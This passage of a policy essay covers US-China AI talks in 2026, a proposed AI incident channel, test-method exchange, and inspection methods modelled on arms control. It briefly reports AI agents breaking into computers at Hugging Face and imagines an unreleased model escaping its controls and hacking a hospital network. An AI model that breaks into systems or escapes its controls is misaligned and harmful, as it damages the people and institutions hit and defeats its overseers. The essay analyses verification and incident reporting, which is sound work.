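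A few days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

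Those gaps are hard to fill. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic rule making companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. One likely trigger, he said, is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as agents built on OpenAI's models had done at the AI company Hugging Face.

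On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the 16th the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips, and Beijing objected. On the 19th Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United Daily News reported that officials had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

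The channel could reveal something about a rival's progress, although it is not meant to and would not have caught any of the past errors. If Washington warned Beijing that an unreleased American model had escaped its controls and broken into a hospital's network, Chinese officials would learn that the model existed and roughly what it could do, which would be rare evidence about the unreleased lead. Each government therefore has a reason to report late, vaguely or not at all, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. A government could also use the channel to deceive, for example by reporting minor accidents with weak models to suggest that it has nothing better.

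Exchanging test methods is safer than exchanging scores, because a government can describe how it measures hacking ability without revealing how well its own models do. If both sides used similar tests, they would at least be measuring the same thing, but each would still have to guess the other's results.

### Agreed inspection

Inspection would give each side evidence that the other had not chosen to release. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogs 28 possible methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which he wrote for a hypothetical treaty that would halt work on more advanced AI. Several of the methods would also help a government that only wanted a better estimate of a rival's progress, and most have precedents.

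Since the 1970s, arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and have forbidden interference with that monitoring. Both countries could make a similar promise about AI data centers without giving up much, because they already photograph each other's sites. Resident inspectors would see far more than satellites do. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, although those plants belong to American companies and the inspectors don't work for a foreign rival.

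The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has used this power. Scher also proposes cash rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. He models the rewards on an American program that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial fraud.

Legal overflights would have exposed the missile gap error early. President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each country let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, but the Soviet Union refused. Inspectors at Soviet reactors would also have exposed the error in the bomb estimate early. AI progress is harder to verify because it depends on methods as much as on hardware. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than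 eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. An inspector could therefore confirm how many chips a large site held and still miss a new method that made them three times as useful.

Governments also have good reasons to refuse inspection. An inspector who counts the chips in a data center learns where it is and how to attack it, and may pick up something about the training methods. Inspection can also expose weakness. Open skies would have exposed Khrushchev's bluff about missiles. Beijing has a similar problem with chips, though it hasn't bluffed to the same extent. If it declared its full stock, Washington would learn how much came from smugglers and foreign data centers, and could use the figures to cut off both.

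A secretive government gets no credit for holding back. Soviet leaders deployed only a few of their first ICBMs but kept quiet about it, so the United States went on preparing for hundreds. If China has no covert AGI program today, it has no easy way to prove that, and a search that found nothing could reduce American suspicions but not end them.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this promise. An army that keeps the promise would look much the same from a satellite as one that breaks it, because the difference is in command software that neither side will show the other.

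Scher suggests that laboratories could reveal less by having an AI system review their code and experiment logs and report to foreign inspectors only whether it had found prohibited work. If a government wanted an estimate rather than a compliance check, the same kind of system might report only a range for the compute used in training. Both sides would need to trust that the system had seen everything, that nobody had tampered with it and that it was competent to judge. Scher lists all three among the unsolved problems.
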